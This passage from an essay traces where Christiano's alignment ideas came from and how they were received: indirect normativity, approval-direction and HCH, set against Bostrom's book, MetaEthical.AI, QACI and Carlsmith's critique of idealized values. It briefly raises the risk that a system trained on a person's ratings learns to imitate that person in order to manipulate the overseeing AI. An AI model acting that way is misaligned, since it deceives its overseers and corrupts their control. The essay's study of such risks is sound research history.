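Christiano says that approval-direction is closely related to what Bostrom calls indirect normativity. He had already credited Bostrom with that term in April 2012, so his use of it need not reflect the book's influence. For a precise definition of what Hugh would approve of, Christiano refers readers to two of his own earlier texts. He also criticizes his earlier proposal for relying on "a truly outlandish process of reflection". Someone who thinks for an immense length of time might stop caring about the real world or decide that they are living in a simulation. He considers "what I would say after a few hours" much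 safer.

Christiano also returned to a danger he had described in 2011 and Bostrom had left out of Box 12. If Arthur learns from examples of Hugh's ratings, the simplest explanation of those ratings might be a program that imitates Hugh in order to influence Arthur. Someone who knew the scheme only from the book would not have known to look for this, which is good evidence that approval-direction grew out of Christiano's blog rather than Bostrom's account of it.

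About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gave a shorter definition, in which the AI chooses the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which its operator would consider *a* a good action upon reflection. He noted that a formal version would need to define "the operator" and "upon reflection". His 2012 construction had tried to define both, using the shortest program as the operator and the imaginary room as the place for reflection. The main change was in what the AI does with the result of that reflection.

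### A person who consults copies of herself

Christiano's next model of reflection also avoided leaving one person alone for a very long time. *Humans consulting HCH* (January 2016) describes Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with proposing a recursive acronym.

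Suppose Hugh has an hour to decide whether a new drug is safe. He could ask one copy of himself to check the chemistry, another to check the trial's statistics, and three more to look for other problems. If each copy also has an hour and asks five questions, and this continues for ten levels below Hugh, the process takes about 12.2 million hours of thought, or almost 1,400 years. Yet nobody thinks for more than an hour, so nobody has time to go mad or turn into a different person. The process requires Hugh to divide the problem into parts that someone can handle in an hour, and some problems may not divide that way.

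A comment under the post suggests how a machine could learn to imitate the process. Programmers first train it to predict Hugh's answers. They then train it to predict the answers he gives when he can consult that predictor, and repeat this with each new predictor. Perfect HCH would take infinitely many rounds, so a real machine could only approach it.

In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls HCH the best precise model he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment". The same phrase is in the title of the August 2014 post that MIRI cited. Christiano also says he had discussed many variants of the process before. The idea therefore developed through successive posts and did not depend on the book.

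The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research connected to LessWrong, republished Christiano's HCH post in November 2018. When a reader later asked where people got the idea that HCH would have the same benefits as a person thinking for a long time, one contributor guessed that it came from very long comment threads between Christiano and others. The contributor thought the safety argument needed only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. Christiano's ideas had many readers by then, but people still discussed them mainly on a forum.

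### The 2012 post as a benchmark

People in the core network also began to associate the term "indirect normativity" with Christiano. In a LessWrong discussion about inferring an AI's goal from human behaviour, one researcher described predicting very long deliberation as the style of "Paul's indirect normativity". The researcher wanted to separate the rational part of people's behaviour from their mistakes and infer a utility function from it. Christiano doubted that people have a definite utility function, since a person may consist of several processes with different goals, or have preferences that change with the options available. He preferred to let the deliberation run until it settled, because that requires predicting what people would conclude but does not require a theory of how their minds are built.

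The researcher also worried that an AI could not predict such a long process exactly, and that nobody had defined a good approximation. Christiano answered that the AI can act while uncertain of the result. Bostrom's notes to Box 12 give much the same answer, but neither Christiano nor the researcher mentioned the book.

In 2021 Wei Dai asked how a new proposal, MetaEthical.AI, compared with the formalization in Christiano's 2012 post, which he preferred for its neutrality about meta-ethics. MetaEthical.AI would examine a detailed model of a person's brain, find the standards the person appeals to when reasoning about what to value, and work out what follows from them. Dai was also concerned that people's moral views depend heavily on the status contests around them, and that some of those contests reward people for refusing to change their minds.

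The designer replied that such biases were a bigger problem for Christiano, whose scheme simulates the whole person, biases included. The simulated people might keep their moral blind spots, go mad in their strange surroundings, or gradually develop different values. The new design would follow only the reasoning that a person's own standards endorse. That is cleaner if someone can separate good reasoning from the rest of a mind, but an error in separating them would affect everything that followed. Dai still saw Christiano's post as the natural comparison nine years after its publication.

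Tamsin Leake's QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") proposal, from 2022 and 2023, has much in common with Christiano's scheme. A person receives a question as a computer file and, after a fixed interval such as a day, saves an answer as another file. The AI then has to work out what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. The person can use an answer to set the next question, so a chain of intervals can add up to a very long deliberation. The final result defines the AI's goal.

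Leake starts with programs that describe whole universes, which Christiano had hoped to avoid, and has the AI look for the two files inside them. This removes the need to separate a person from her surroundings, but the AI must find the right files and know what it means to replace one. Leake's intervals are also short and set in ordinary life, which is closer to Christiano's later thinking than to the imaginary room of 2012. The resemblance does not establish which of Christiano's texts, if any, Leake started from.

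The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more general difficulty in his 2021 essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values". Many people think they should value whatever an improved version of themselves would value. Carlsmith points out that there are many ways to improve someone, and they may lead to different values. A person might come to value different things after a thousand years of studying alone than after a thousand years among friends. If no further fact determines which process is right, the person has to choose using the values they have now.

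This is a problem for CEV, the 2012 scheme and HCH, since each depends on choosing one idealized process. They could still be useful. If most reasonable processes agree that people should survive and keep their options open, an AI could act on that agreement. But by choosing the process, the designers would still be making some of the choices about values themselves.

### Readers who started with the book

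Readers outside this circle more often cite Bostrom, though usually for chapter 13. One writer on the Alignment Forum cited chapter 14 for the question of which value to give an AI if we could give it any, and answered by quoting a later description of CEV by Yudkowsky.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on indirect normativity also cited the book before Christiano's post was added, even though the post's title contains the term. In an early version, Pablo listed only the book and a 2013 post by Yudkowsky. Little new work has started from the entry. Only one post carries its tag, a proposal from June 2023 that received two points and no comments.

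The clearest case of someone learning Christiano's scheme from Box 12 is *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the 2023 blog post that objected to the scheme's hidden ethical choices. The post credits Christiano by name but discusses Bostrom's version. It questions whether the scheme makes the original problem easier, since philosophers disagree about the methods of ethics as well as its conclusions. It favors CEV, which seems more democratic than handing the decision to what it calls a "philosopher-sovereign". Bostrom had made the two proposals easy for a newcomer to compare by describing both in one book.

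The table shows what each writer took from the book and what they took from elsewhere.

| Writer | From Bostrom or his book | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | The dangers of AI, value learning, and the idea of asking what people would conclude after more thought | Christiano's August 2014 post, for a method |
| Bostrom, December 2014 | CEV and indirect normativity | Yudkowsky's 2004 document for both, and Dewey's paper for indirect normativity |
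| Christiano, on approval-direction | The term "indirect normativity" | His own earlier texts, for precise definitions |
| Armstrong, 2015 | The dangers of badly chosen values | Dewey's paper for value learning, and a LessWrong post for a principle about evidence |
| Brundage, 2015 | The case for taking superintelligence seriously | Blog posts by Hanson and Grace, for doubts about how fast AI could improve |
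| Goertzel, 2015 | The case that AI is dangerous | Yudkowsky's writing, as the origin of the book's main ideas |
| Dai, 2021 | Nothing | Christiano's 2012 post, as a standard of comparison |
| Pablo, last edited 2022 | Chapter 13, for indirect normativity | Christiano's 2012 post and a 2013 post by Yudkowsky |
| *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, 2023 | Christiano's scheme | CEV, which it credits to Yudkowsky |

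Only the last of these writers relied on the book for Christiano's scheme. Those who knew his blog cited it instead, and the two reviewers, who had read the book closely, did not discuss the scheme. The table's latest entry is from November 2023, so it cannot show whether researchers still used either version in 2025 and 2026.
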